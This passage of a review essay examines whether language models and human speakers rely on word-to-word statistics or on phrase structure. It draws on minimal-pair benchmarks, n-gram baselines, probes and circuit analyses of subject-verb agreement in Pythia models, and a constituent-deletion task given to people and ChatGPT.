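| *A sketch of lights doesn't / don't appear* | 24 | 76 | 80 | 81 |
| *Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer / suffers* | 22 | 63 | 66 | 86 |
| *Craig explored that grocery store / stores* | 88 | 92 | 99 | 96 |
| *Tracy praises those lucky guys* / *guy* | 52 | 87 | 98 | 95 |
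| *Danielle finds out that / who many organizations have alarmed Chad* | 83 | 97 | 97 | 97 |
| *Nina has learned who / that most men sound like* | 18 | 43 | 55 | 77 |

When the subject is next to the verb, the 5-gram model does nearly as well as the LSTM. With an attractor in between, it does much worse than chance, because *lights don't* is more likely than *lights doesn't*. The word *sketch* is inside the model's four-word window, but *A sketch of lights* probably never appeared in its training data, so the model has to use the statistics of shorter strings. Even one adjective between *those* and *guys* reduces its score to about chance. Both neural models mostly get these pairs right, though attractors lower their scores too.

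The last two rows show that testing only the Danielle sentences would make both neural models seem to have mastered the rule. A model that always preferred *that* to *who* would score 100% on the Danielle sentences and 0% on the Nina sentences. The LSTM's scores of 97% and 43% tend toward this pattern, and GPT-2 is barely above chance on the Nina sentences.

Across the 67 sets, the LSTM's scores correlated with the 5-gram model's at 0.59, while GPT-2's correlated at 0.39. The LSTM shared more of the 5-gram model's strengths and weaknesses than GPT-2 did. Local statistics may explain more of the behaviour of weaker networks, although some sets could be hard for every model.

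### Simple programs that pass

Much of the case for the statistical explanation comes from simple programs that pass tests meant to require grammar. Kodner and Gupta (2020), in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models*, repeated a test that Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen devised in 2019. The test imitated priming, in which people find a sentence structure easier after meeting others like it, and did not use minimal pairs. Prasad and colleagues trained an LSTM a little further on 20 sentences of one type and measured how much its surprisal fell on 50 new sentences. The seven types included *The cake that the baker baked impressed the customers* and *The baker that baked the cake impressed the customers*. Surprisal fell more when the training and test sentences were the same type, which Prasad and colleagues took as evidence that the network represents structure.

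Kodner and Gupta found the same pattern for six of the seven types with an n-gram model that used at most the previous three words. Word pairs can help because the *cake* type often contains *that the* and the *baker* type never does. They also found it for six types with the LSTM after shuffling the words of the 20 training sentences, which left vocabulary as the only clue. Both effects were weaker than the original, so the network may also have learned some structure. But the test showed only whether an effect existed, and word strings or vocabulary alone can produce one.

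Vázquez Martínez, Heuser and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition*, made a similar argument about minimal pairs. They trained a word 5-gram model and a part-of-speech 5-gram model on the same speech to children as BabyBERTa, a small Transformer. At least one of the two beat BabyBERTa on 23 of BLiMP's 67 sets and on 11 of the 23 sets in Zorro, a benchmark with simpler vocabulary. However, counting sets where either model beat BabyBERTa favors the n-grams, and their averages were much lower than BabyBERTa's. On BLiMP, BabyBERTa scored 60.7%, the word model 50.7% and the part-of-speech model 37.9%.

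Vázquez Martínez and colleagues also hand-wrote rules that refer only to particular words and their positions. In one Zorro set, for example, the grammatical sentence is always the one whose third-to-last word is *the*. Such rules scored 94% on Zorro and 84% on BLiMP. So when one template generates a thousand pairs, a model may be able to pass without learning the grammar that the pairs are supposed to test. The scores aren't evidence that networks use the same rules, since the researchers tailored each rule to its set.

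An even simpler program seemed to do well in Păpușoi and Nisioi (2025), *A Comparison of Elementary Baselines for BabyLM*. It added up the frequencies of a sentence's words, ignored their order, and scored 66.3% on BLiMP. The reason turned out to be a flaw in the scoring. In 22 of the 67 sets, both sentences contain the same words in different orders, so the program gave them equal totals, and the evaluation software counted ties as correct. On the other 45 sets the program scored 49.8%, which is chance. The ties account for the whole advantage:

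(22 × 100 + 45 × 49.8) ÷ 67 = 66.3

The same study includes a fairer comparison, between models trained on the same 10 million words. A 5-gram model scored 63.4% on BLiMP, and a Transformer called GPT-BERT scored 79.6%. A 6-gram model scored less than one percentage point higher than a bigram model. So the Transformer's advantage did not come from training on more text, and apparently not from using slightly longer word sequences either.

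### Nonsense sentences and new word pairs

A model might also do well because it remembers which verb forms go with which subjects. Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* using BERT, a Transformer that learns to fill in missing words from the words on both sides. They trained it themselves on 2.3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, so they knew which subjects and verbs had occurred in the same training sentence.

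They used 23,298 natural sentences and about 7.5 million nonsense ones, such as *The sheepdog of basic needs providers reviews a damaging effect*. They made the nonsense sentences by combining 200 nouns, 336 verbs and 56 sentence frames, and only the subject showed which form of the verb was right. The table gives the percentage of wrong choices and the results of two simple strategies.

| Strategy or model | Natural, pair seen | Natural, pair unseen | Nonsense, pair seen | Nonsense, pair unseen |
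|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the more frequent verb form | 39.1 | 39.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| Choose the form seen more often with this subject | 22.9 | 50.0 | 41.2 | 50.0 |
| BERT | 3.3 | 8.8 | 15.6 | 17.6 |

In nonsense sentences, BERT did almost as well with new noun-verb pairs as with familiar ones. Memorizing pairs can't explain this, because the strategy based on them did no better than guessing on new ones. BERT must have learned something more general, such as which nouns and verbs are singular.

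Word frequency still had a large effect. In nonsense sentences, BERT chose the wrong verb form 2.2% of the time when the right form was at least 16 times as common as the wrong one, and 62.5% of the time when the wrong form was at least 16 times as common as the right one. Some frequency gaps are much larger. *Combat* is 102 times as common as *combats*, partly because it is also a noun. Under the agreement rule, these frequencies should not matter once the subject is known.

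To check that frequency caused the errors, Wei and colleagues retrained BERT several times while controlling how often 60 chosen verbs appeared in the training data. When singular and plural forms were equally common, errors fell as both became more frequent. In a separate experiment, errors rose when they made the incorrect form more common without changing the frequency of the correct one.

These two effects seem to have different causes. Wei and colleagues trained small classifiers, called probes, to read grammatical number from BERT's internal state. For rare verbs, the probes often could not identify whether the form was singular or plural, which suggests that BERT had not learned enough about the verb to apply the agreement rule. When one form was much more common than the other, the probes could still identify the number of the correct form, but BERT often chose the more common form.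 Frequency may override a rule that BERT has learned, or BERT may have no such rule. Either way, the effect comes from the frequency of single words, so it does not directly support the claim about transition probability.

### What probability reveals about grammar

Chomsky also argued in 1957 that a ranking of word strings by probability would mix grammatical and ungrammatical ones together. Hu and colleagues agree, but explain why minimal pairs can still be informative. They assume that a writer first chooses a message and then either words it correctly or makes an error. Each message has one correct wording, errors are rare and usually small, and their likelihood depends little on the message. With some further assumptions, this gives approximately

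log P(grammatical sentence) = log P(message)

log P(ungrammatical sentence) = log P(intended message) + log P(error)

In their example about the moon, suppose, with invented numbers, that the message "the moon emerges" has a probability of one in a million, "the moons emerge" one in a billion, and a particular agreement error one in a hundred. The ungrammatical *The moon emerge* then has a probability of one in 100 million, ten times that of the grammatical *The moons emerge*. But it is a hundredth as probable as *The moon emerges*, the grammatical sentence with the same message. GPT-2 also gives *The moon emerge* a higher probability than *The moons emerge*.

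Hu and colleagues drew three predictions from this and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese:

1. The log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair should rise and fall together, because both depend on the message. They did, and the correlation was generally weaker when the two sentences differed more in meaning.
2. The larger the difference in log probability within a pair, the larger the difference in how acceptable people find the two sentences. This held in both languages. In English the link was weaker for less closely matched pairs, as predicted, but in Chinese there was no clear sign of this.
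3. Probability should separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when they are not in pairs. If one picks a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence at random, the grammatical one had the higher score at most 75% of the time, even after adjustments for length and word frequency.

The third result counters the criticism that a model with real knowledge of grammar should have a probability threshold that separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. A model can be sensitive to grammar without such a threshold, because some messages are much more likely than others. Hu and colleagues add that loosely matched sentence pairs can make models look worse than they are. Their example is the 2023 study by Vázquez Martínez and colleagues, in which a trigram model did as well as BabyBERTa on sentences from linguistics publications.

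This theory supports minimal pairs as a method, but it doesn't explain how a model comes to give one sentence in a pair a higher probability than the other. Hu and colleagues did not test n-gram models, and the first and third predictions would probably hold for those too. A rare word lowers the n-gram probability of both sentences in a pair, and it can make a grammatical sentence less probable than an unrelated ungrammatical one.

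### Grammaticality inside the network

Another approach is to look for a record of grammaticality in the network itself. A Transformer represents each point in a sentence as a long list of numbers. In July 2026, Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used a very simple probe on the lists from 25 models:

θ = average list for grammatical sentences − average list for ungrammatical sentences

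The probe subtracts the overall average of the lists from a new sentence's list, multiplies the result by θ, number by number, and adds up the products. If the total is above zero, it classifies the sentence as grammatical. The probe is too simple to learn a complicated grammar of its own. When Li and Kim fitted it to sentences from linguistics publications and tested it on BLiMP, it worked on from 13% of the sets for the smallest model to 94% for the best. In a further test, the signal appeared at the word where a sentence became ungrammatical but not at the word before.

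The probe might have detected probability instead of grammar, since ungrammatical sentences are usually less probable. To test this, Li and Kim reversed this pattern in the sentences they used to fit the probe. They took the ungrammatical sentences from the most probable fifth and the grammatical ones from the least probable fifth, always from sets other than the one being tested. A probe that relied on probability should then have done no better than chance on new sentences. But accuracy fell by at most 3.19 percentage points, and for some models it rose.

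The result is evidence that these networks encode something about grammaticality that differs from the probability of the whole sentence. But the signal is modest, since the probes averaged only 66.6% on English even for the five models where it was strongest. The probes also responded to some other contrasts, such as plausibility, though far less often. Li and Kim did not test nonsense words or show that the networks use this information when they predict words.

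A probe that detected unlikely word pairs might still pass the test after Li and Kim's reversal. The probability of a whole sentence depends heavily on its length and on how rare its words are, so a short sentence of common words can be probable overall and still contain one very unlikely pair, such as *those guy*. Ruling out that possibility would require matching the sentences' n-gram probabilities at the word where the error appears.

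### Which tests can separate the explanations?

A test in which the verb directly follows its subject can't distinguish local statistics from structure, because both favour the same answer. Nonsense sentences and unseen word pairs rule out memory for particular word combinations, but not a bigram model with word classes, like Pereira's, which could learn that singular verbs tend to follow singular nouns. To rule out such a model, the test also needs an attractor or some distance between subject and verb.

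Another test uses phrases that end in the same words, such as *The key to the cabinet in the hall* and *The keys to the cabinet in the hall*. A 5-gram model predicts the same next word after both because it uses only the last four words, *cabinet in the hall*. A model that gives *is* a higher probability after the first phrase than after the second must therefore be using earlier words. This comparison is like the one with *deserved* in garden-path sentences, and it requires no assumption about the n-gram model's training text.

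A model can use earlier words without using phrases. Vázquez Martínez and colleagues point out that the subject in BLiMP's attractor sentences is always the first noun, so a model could pass by remembering that noun's number. A sentence like *Near the cabinets, the key to the boxes is missing* would expose this shortcut, because the subject, *key*, is singular, while the first noun and the noun nearest the verb are both plural.

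Comparing probabilities can't fully distinguish predicting from the whole context from using sentence structure, because a network that builds phrases would also produce next-word probabilities. Probes can find information inside a network, but they don't show that the network uses it. A stronger test would change the network's internal record of whether the subject is plural, without changing the words, and check whether the more probable verb form changes too.

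## How do language models combine word-to-word statistics with structure as they learn?

A language model begins training with random weights, so its first predictions have nothing to do with English. At each training step, a program feeds it a batch of text and adjusts the weights to make that text more probable. The developers of the Pythia models saved copies at many of the 143,000 steps, each of which covered about two million tokens. Researchers can therefore check when a model stops matching verbs to the nearest noun and starts matching them to the subject. They can also alter a network's internal record of the subject, which is a stronger test than using probes.

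### From single words to longer strings

Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared 1,418 saved copies of language models, most of them Pythia models, with n-gram statistics. They also trained 18 smaller models on identical text: six Transformers, six RWKV models (a modern type of recurrent network), and six Mamba models, which, like recurrent networks, carry a running state from word to word. They recorded the log probability each model gave to the next word after 77,999 sentence beginnings from the web, none of which occurred in the training text.

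The n-gram probabilities came from counts of the text each model had trained on, for strings of one to five words. If a five-word string never occurred, the researchers dropped its first word, looked up the remaining four and multiplied the result by 0.4, repeating this as often as necessary. The rule has the name Stupid Backoff. Suppose that *keys to the cabinet are* never occurred, and that the only part of it ending in *are* that did occur was *cabinet are*. With the invented transition probability of 0.01 from the first section, the five-gram score for *are* is

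0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.00064

If the longer strings ending in *is* are missing too, the score for *is* shrinks by the same factor and stays 12 times as high. A five-gram score may therefore contain no more information than a bigram score for rare strings.

In every family of models, the correlation with word frequency peaked first, followed by those with bigram probability, trigram probability, and so on up to five-grams. As the correlations with longer strings rose, those with shorter strings fell, and they fell further in larger models. The order does not depend on the Transformer design. From step 80 onwards, the log probabilities from the 18 specially trained models correlated with one another at 0.93 or more, regardless of design. Fully trained Transformers still resemble bigram models to some extent. In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) report correlations with bigram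 surprisal of 0.74 for a Pythia model with 70 million parameters, 0.63 for one with a billion, and 0.58 for GPT-2 Large.

Michaelov and colleagues also predicted the models' log probabilities from three measures at once: word frequency, five-gram probability, and how close a word's meaning was to the meaning of the words before it. Early in training, the weight on frequency rose sharply. It then fell while the weight on five-gram probability rose, and later both weights levelled off. Together, the three measures explained up to 98% of the variation in a model's log probabilities, and at least half from about step 128 onwards.

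The 98% figure comes from the point in training when frequency mattered most and the models had learned little more than which words are common. The share fell as training continued, most of all in the largest Pythia models, which by then outscored the smaller ones on standard tests. Frequency still had some weight at the end of training, which Michaelov and colleagues interpret as a bias towards common words. Another explanation is that five-gram scores are crude for rare strings, so a good predictor would differ from them, and word frequency could account for some of the differences.

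### Why good predictors resemble n-gram models

A word's log probability in its full context always equals its log probability after the previous word plus an adjustment for everything earlier:

log P(word | whole context) = log P(word | previous word) + adjustment

If the two parts on the right vary equally and independently, the first part has a correlation of 1 ÷ √2, or about 0.71, with the total. This is true however the predictor computes its probabilities. Even a perfect predictor that built a syntax tree for every sentence could have a correlation of about 0.7 with bigram probability, close to the figures for fully trained models. Such a correlation can't show that a model computes bigram probabilities or that it ignores structure.

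The changes during training are better evidence. If a model's predictions move towards bigram predictions and then away from them, the model must have relied more on nearby words when its predictions were closest to the bigram ones than it did later. But these correlations average over all kinds of words, and attractors are too rare to affect them much.

### Three phases in learning agreement

Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, tracked subject-verb agreement directly in Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. They used ten models of each size, which differed in their random starting points, and compared the right and wrong forms of the verb after beginnings like *The athlete near the bikes*. The table shows how three simple strategies would do on such a test with *is* and *are*.

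| Beginning | Always choose *is* | Match the nearest noun | Match the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The key* | right | right | right |
| *The keys* | wrong | right | right |
| *The key to the cabinet* | right | right | right |
| *The key to the cabinets* | right | wrong | right |
| *The keys to the cabinet* | wrong | wrong | right |
| *The keys to the cabinets* | wrong | right | right |

The models went through these strategies roughly in order. At first they nearly always favoured *is*, which occurs 2.06 billion times in their training text, compared with 816 million for *are*. Between about steps 128 and 512, they improved sharply on plural subjects with no second noun or with a plural one. They did not improve on sentences like *The keys to the cabinet*, and they became much worse on sentences like *The key to the cabinets*. After that, they improved on every type of sentence.

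An average over all the sentences largely hides this. On the four beginnings with two nouns, the first two strategies both score 50%, so a model could switch completely from one to the other without changing its average. In the second phase, the nearby noun helps when it has the same number as the subject, because it corrects the bias towards *is*. But in *The key to the cabinets*, it overrides the subject and leads the models to choose *are*, where they had previously been right simply because *is* is common.

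The early bias went the other way for verbs such as *know*, which is about 12 times as common as *knows*. The phases generally came later for verbs whose singular form consists of two tokens, such as *admires*. Michaelov and Arnett suggest that this is because the ending that makes *admires* singular is its second token. The noun is then two tokens back, so linking it to the ending takes a trigram instead of a bigram. This explanation fits the order in which n-gram correlations peak.

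They leave open whether the models in this phase behave strictly like n-gram models or have a more general ability whose range is growing. Adding the models' accuracies on phrases like *The key to the cabinets* and *The keys to the cabinets* would help to decide. A bigram model predicts the verb from *cabinets* alone, so it gets one of the two right and the other wrong, and its accuracies on the two types add up to 100%. A higher total would mean that the subject already had some influence.

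### A bigram model inside the network

A model's predictions can move away from bigrams even if it still uses the parts that produced its early predictions. Chang and Bergen looked for such parts in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to a billion parameters. Each Transformer layer consists mainly of attention heads, which bring in information from earlier words, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of neurons that processes each word's position separately. A bigram prediction uses only the current word, so in principle it needs no attention.

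Their method switches parameters off without retraining them. Each parameter gets a multiplier between 0 and 1, and the search adjusts the multipliers to make this sum as small as possible:

mismatch with bigram probabilities + λ × average multiplier

The second term penalises keeping parameters, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The procedure gradually pushes every multiplier towards 0 or 1, so each parameter ends up either in the subnetwork or out of it. The search excludes the embeddings, the tables that convert tokens to lists of numbers and back.

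In the billion-parameter Pythia model, a subnetwork of 1.4 million parameters, or 0.17% of those outside the embeddings, was enough to reach a correlation of 0.959 with bigram surprisal. About 82% of the subnetwork's parameters were in MLPs, with the largest group in the first layer. On its own, the subnetwork from GPT-2 large generated text like "The first round and the best way to the best possible."

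Removing the bigram subnetwork left a model that could only repeat a single common token, which in GPT-2 large was a line break. Removing a random set of parameters of the same size, spread over the layers in the same way, had almost no effect. Chang and Bergen also searched for the small set of parameters that best preserved the full model's predictions. In the billion-parameter Pythia model, that set contained 38% of the bigram subnetwork, about 15 times the overlap expected by chance.

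The subnetwork also persisted through training. It reproduced bigrams best at around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model most resembled them. By the end of training it was less compact, with the correlation achievable using 500,000 parameters falling from 0.949 to 0.919.

These results don't prove that a finished model makes a bigram prediction and then refines it, and Chang and Bergen do not claim that it does. The search can itself create bigram behaviour. When they put trained embeddings into a billion-parameter network with otherwise random weights and set no limit on the subnetwork's size, the search found a subnetwork with a correlation of 0.986. The removal test is ambiguous too. If the subnetwork supplied only word-pair statistics, a model without it might still make some use of the wider context. Instead, the model repeats one token, which suggests that the missing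 parameters do something every prediction depends on. One candidate is the first layer's conversion of the current word into a form closer to a prediction of the next one, which the subnetwork partly reproduces.

### Changing the subject's number inside the network

Subject-verb agreement needs attention, because an MLP at the verb's position has no access to the subject. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (October 2026) traced how the subject's number reaches the verb in the billion-parameter Pythia model. They used pairs of sentence beginnings, such as *The guard near the doctors* and *The guards near the doctors*, and counted a pair as correct only if the model favoured the right verb after both. A bigram model would score zero, because both beginnings end in the same word.

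They measured the model's preference with an agreement gap:

gap = log (probability of right verb ÷ probability of wrong verb)

The average gap was 3.48 in natural logarithms, which makes the right verb about 32 times as likely as the wrong one. They then selected 18 neurons and one attention head and altered them in two ways, without changing the words. First they replaced the activity of these parts with its average over many sentences, which removes the information about number. The gap fell to 0.76, so the selected parts accounted for

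(3.48 − 0.76) ÷ 3.48 = 78%

of it. Next they replaced the activity with that from the other sentence in the pair, so that the model read *guard* but these parts behaved as if it had read *guards*. The gap became −2.29, which means that the model now made the wrong verb about ten times as likely as the right one. Replacing the subject itself would have taken the gap to −3.48, so the swap achieved

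(3.48 + 2.29) ÷ (3.48 + 3.48) = 83%

of the full effect.

Ten neurons at the subject are active for plural nouns and almost inactive for singular nouns and other words. The attention head, in a late layer, carries this signal to the point where the model predicts the verb. There, three neurons promote the right verb form and five others oppose it. Almost all of the head's effect comes through one of the 256 dimensions of its output.

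The same parts also controlled agreement in sentences that Yao and colleagues had not used to find them. The swap produced 82% of the full effect with new subjects, 85% with 36 new verbs, 80% to 89% with relative clauses, and 82% in 80 sentences based on Wikipedia text. Memory for particular word pairs can't explain these results. A rule of agreeing with the first noun can't either, because the model still agreed with *guard* or *guards* after openings such as *At the office*. However, a rule of agreeing with the first noun that doesn't follow a preposition would work in all these tests. The experiment therefore shows that the model stores and uses the subject's number, but not that it finds the subject by building a tree.

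The result was much weaker in one test, which put an adverb before the verb, as in *The guard near the doctors often*. The swap achieved only 42% of the full effect, even though the model preferred the right verb as strongly as before, so other parts of the model must have contributed more. Yao and colleagues suggest that their neurons at the verb may be specific to predictions made right after a noun phrase. If so, the word before the verb helps determine which neurons apply the subject's number. They also chose the final set partly by hand, and they don't present it as the model's complete mechanism for agreement.

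Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, found a similar one-dimensional signal in six models, the largest of which has 32 billion parameters. Reversing the signal after *The key next to the cabinets* lowered the probability of *is* from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of *are* from 0.06 to 0.75. When Schiffman altered the signal while GPT-2 was generating text, the model wrote "all men is created equal". These results show that such a signal is not unique to Pythia, but because the intervention acts at the point of prediction, they don't show how grammatical number is carried there from the subject.

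### Outgrown or built upon?

Yao and colleagues also followed the mechanism through training. The billion-parameter model got fewer than 2% of pairs right at step 512 and 99% at step 2,000. It was learning agreement at about two billion tokens, when Pythia models come closest to bigram statistics and fit human reading times best. At step 2,000, about 555 neurons at the subject were needed to account for half the effect, compared with only about 31 at the end of training. By then, a different attention head did most of the transport. Agreement became more concentrated while the bigram subnetwork in the same model became more diffuse.

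Language models may outgrow n-grams, or they may keep word-pair statistics and add to them as they learn. Their predictions do move away from short strings, and after step 2,000 the subject usually determines the verb. The survival of the bigram subnetwork suggests that word-pair statistics remain, but this evidence is weak because the search finds such a subnetwork so easily. A better test would be to switch off the agreement neurons and head in a finished model. If word-pair statistics remain, the verb should then agree with the nearest noun. Yao and colleagues did switch off those components, but they averaged the result over singular and plural nearby nouns, which hides any such effect.

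Errors late in training show that at least nearby nouns keep some influence. The billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 99% to 94.8% by the end of training, and its remaining errors came in sentences where the nearby noun differed in number from the subject.

But this influence need not come from word pairs. Von der Malsburg and Padó (2026), in *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing*, tested eleven fully trained Transformers on sentences from Wagers and colleagues, such as *The slogan on the posters unsurprisingly were designed*. Changing *poster* to *posters* lowered the surprisal of the incorrect *were* by 2.4 bits but had no reliable effect across models on the correct *was*. People show the same pattern. The word before the verb is always *unsurprisingly*, so a bigram model would predict no change. Even with *posters*, the models gave *was* about 30 times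 the probability of *were*, down from about 150 times with *poster*.

However, in relative clauses like *who the reviewer praises*, where the verb's subject is the second noun in the sentence, the models' predictions differed widely from one another, and none reproduced the human pattern. The shortcut of agreeing with the first noun that doesn't follow a preposition also fails in these sentences, so they would be a stricter test of the neurons and attention head that Yao and colleagues identified. In their own relative-clause sentences, Yao and colleagues tested only the main verb, whose subject is the first noun.

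## What do other tasks and brain recordings show about phrases and word strings?

Reading times and next-word probabilities give only indirect evidence about phrases. Liu, Xiang and Ding (2025), in *Active use of latent tree-structured sentence representation in humans and large language models*, looked for phrases with a guessing game. A participant learns that a man called John says *She had* instead of *She had an idea*, then guesses what John would say instead of *We put some orders together*. A participant who answers *We put together* has deleted a constituent, *some orders*, whereas the answer *We put some* deletes *orders together*, which is not a constituent.

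Nobody tells the participants that the game involves phrases, or even deleting words. A single example fits many rules, such as dropping the last two words or dropping whatever follows the verb. If people still mostly delete constituents, that suggests they divide sentences into constituents.

### Deleting phrases after one example

The study tested 372 native speakers of English, native speakers of Chinese, and Chinese speakers who also knew English. Many of the sentences came from newspapers and magazines, and linguists had already drawn trees for them. People deleted constituents significantly more often than if they had chosen words at random. They did so more than 90% of the time in short sentences like *His family lived in an old farmhouse*, but often less than 75% of the time in newspaper sentences.

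The study's peer review file gives more detail for one set of newspaper sentences. In 17.2% of the tests, people added words, reordered them or left the sentence unchanged instead of deleting anything. They deleted a multi-word string that was not a constituent in only 7.3%. ChatGPT deleted a constituent in 62% of the English tests and 47% of the Chinese ones. With several examples instead of one, its rates rose to 78% and 52%. GPT-4, Claude 3, Gemini 1 and Llama 3 behaved much like ChatGPT on a second set. ChatGPT's answers depended more on the wording of the instructions than people's did. When the instructions attributed the odd sentences to a man who had had a stroke, it sometimes added "uh" and "um".

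The participants also had to decide which constituent to delete. Suppose the example shortens *This boy needs your help* to *This boy needs*, and the new sentence is *Most people live in rural areas*. They could delete *rural areas*, because it is a noun phrase like *your help*, or *in rural areas*, because it comes directly under the verb phrase, as *your help* does. People and ChatGPT both preferred the second rule in English and the first in Chinese, even when the sentences had the same structure and word order in both languages.

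The high scores on these short sentences are weaker evidence for trees than they seem. In each sentence, a preposition and a noun phrase follow the verb, so a participant could always remove a constituent by deleting everything after the verb, without building a tree. The same is true of nonsense sentences like *The obvious summer lies on the retrieval*, where ChatGPT deleted constituents more than 70% of the time. Newspaper sentences are a better test. In *We put some orders together*, for instance, deleting everything after the verb would remove *some orders together*, which is not a constituent.

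### From deletions to a tree

Liu and colleagues then used the deletions to reconstruct whole trees. They paired the same sentence with many different examples, which led people to delete different parts of it. A deletion fits a tree if the deleted string is one of the tree's constituents. The preprint, *Active Use of Latent Constituency Representation in both Humans and Large Language Models* (2024), illustrates the method with invented results for *John found the cat*.

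| Deleted string | Share of deletions | In [John [found [the cat]]]? | In [[John found] [the cat]]? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *the cat* | 0.53 | yes | yes |
| *found the cat* | 0.44 | yes | no |
| *John found* | 0.03 | no | yes |
| Share explained | | 0.97 | 0.56 |

The first tree is the better one. A longer sentence has far too many possible trees to check one by one, so Liu and colleagues used a standard parsing algorithm called CKY, which starts with short strings and works up to the whole sentence:

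score of a string = its share of deletions + the best total score from splitting it in two

The score of *the cat* is 0.53. The score of *found the cat* is 0.97, which is its own 0.44 plus 0.53 for its best split. The whole sentence can split after *John* (0.97), after *found* (0.56) or after *the* (0.03). The algorithm chooses the highest-scoring split, after *John*, and records where each string was divided, which gives the tree.

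This algorithm produces a tree from any set of deletions, even random ones, so the test is how many deletions the tree explains. For Chinese speakers tested in English, the best trees explained nearly 80% of deletions, significantly more than chance. Native speakers and ChatGPT gave similar results. When Liu and colleagues asked ChatGPT to draw syntax trees directly, those trees explained fewer deletions than the ones reconstructed from its deletions. ChatGPT therefore doesn't seem to choose what to delete by first producing the tree it would draw if asked.

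People could get a high score without using phrases inside phrases. If they divided the sentence into [*John*] [*found*] [*the cat*] and always deleted one of these groups, a tree would explain every deletion, even though they had used the kind of flat sequence that Frank and colleagues propose. The evidence for nesting comes from sentences where people sometimes delete *the cat* and sometimes *found the cat*. No single flat division contains both groups, although people might divide a sentence differently on different occasions. A reader commenting on Language Log's *LLMs and tree-structuring* (2025) similarly argued that recognising one constituent is not the same as representing a whole sentence as a nested tree.

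### Could word pairs predict the deletions?

The same reader suggested that participants might simply delete words that often occur together. To rule out simpler explanations, the first version of the study used an LSTM trained only on the deletion task. The network received each word's position and a list of numbers summarising the contexts in which the word usually occurs. After one example it did no better than chance, but after about 50 it matched people and ChatGPT on the first set of sentences. One referee called this baseline "not particularly informative", and questioned how much linguistic knowledge the task required if a network could learn it so quickly. Another recommended using GPT-2 instead.

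The published version uses a GPT-2 network that had not been trained on ordinary text. On the first set of newspaper sentences, it needed about 100 examples with answers to match ChatGPT and about 500 to match people. On a set with more varied constituents, it needed about 100 to match ChatGPT and 3,000 to match people. This shows that the game is hard to learn from scratch. But people and ChatGPT have had far more chance than this network to learn which words follow which, so the comparison can't show whether their advantage comes from knowledge of phrases or of word statistics.

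Liu and colleagues also tested which properties best distinguished the deleted strings from random ones: whether the string was a constituent, two measures of the grammatical links between its words, its length, and its position in the sentence. Constituent status worked best, except for ChatGPT in Chinese, where the grammatical links did about as well. The comparisons didn't include transition probability, so they don't test the simplest statistical explanation. On Language Log, Liberman objected that the study mostly ignores how much word-pair statistics reveal about constituents. His own word-pair counts correctly grouped phrases like *sickle cell anemia*.

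A suitable baseline could divide each sentence where the transition probability is lowest. In *The students look at the complex equation*, *at* often follows *look* and *the* often follows *at*, but *complex* rarely follows *the*. The baseline would probably cut after *the*, leaving the group *look at the*, which is not a constituent. People rarely deleted such strings in sentences of this kind. I expect simple transition probability to do badly here, but a measure based on word classes, or one that also used later words, might do better.

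Most deletions in this task were constituents, but associations between words affected which constituent people deleted. People were more likely to keep the preposition and delete only the noun phrase when the verb and preposition commonly go together, as *look* and *at* do. In English, the strength of this association, taken from a dictionary of common word combinations, correlated with the preference for deleting only the noun phrase at 0.44 for people and 0.56 for ChatGPT.

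The referee who criticised the LSTM also suggested that people might rely on grammar learned at school. Liu and colleagues replied that people's performance did not change significantly over the 24 tests. This is evidence against gradual learning during the experiment, but people who used school grammar from the first test would also show no change. Testing young children, as suggested in the preprint, would be more informative.

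### Priming by strings that aren't phrases

People also respond to strings that cut across phrases. Nielsen and Christiansen (2023), in *Does he hears a prime I prefer the?*, asked volunteers to decide as quickly as possible whether three words, such as *of the best* or *under while scar*, could be part of an English sentence. The first string could be, but it is not a constituent, because the noun phrase that starts with *the* is incomplete.

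Some volunteers saw *of the best* just after *in a short*, which has the same word classes in the same order: a preposition, a determiner (a word like *a* or *the*) and an adjective. Others saw it after *and I must*, whose classes are different. The first string (the prime) never shared a word with the second (the target). Matching and non-matching primes were also similar in length, closeness in meaning to the target, and frequency, including the frequency of their word pairs and of the whole string. Familiarity with particular words or word pairs therefore can't easily explain a difference between the two conditions.

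| Previous string | First experiment (40 people) | Second experiment (57 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Same word classes in the same order | 849 ms | 1,058 ms |
| Different word classes | 881 ms | 1,089 ms |
| Same word classes in reverse order | – | 1,116 ms |

Seeing the same sequence of classes saved 32 milliseconds in the first experiment and 31 in the second, though the second figure is less certain because its 95% interval just included zero. The 58-millisecond difference between the same order and the reversed order was clearer, and it shows that the benefit depended on the order of the classes.

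Priming of two-word patterns could produce the whole effect, so the result doesn't show that people store three-word patterns as units. Two strings that share a preposition, determiner and adjective also share two overlapping pairs, preposition–determiner and determiner–adjective. A prime that shared only one of these pairs with its target would help to test this explanation.

Nielsen and Christiansen also looked for such repetition in recorded telephone conversations. They counted three-class strings that one speaker used just after the other, but excluded repeated wording and repetitions that a shared larger constituent could explain. For example, *I have four cats* after *You said you have four cats* counted as no priming. The average score was only 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1, but it was reliably higher than for turns paired at random from different conversations. Part of this difference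 may come from topic, because people discussing the same thing are likely to build similar sentences. Shuffling the turns within each conversation would give a better comparison.

In an earlier study of telephone conversations, Reitter and Keller (2007) found that speakers were less likely to repeat pairs of word classes that crossed a phrase boundary than pairs inside a phrase. But speakers did repeat the boundary-crossing pairs over longer stretches of conversation. Nielsen and Christiansen argue that two words may be too few to capture a structural pattern.

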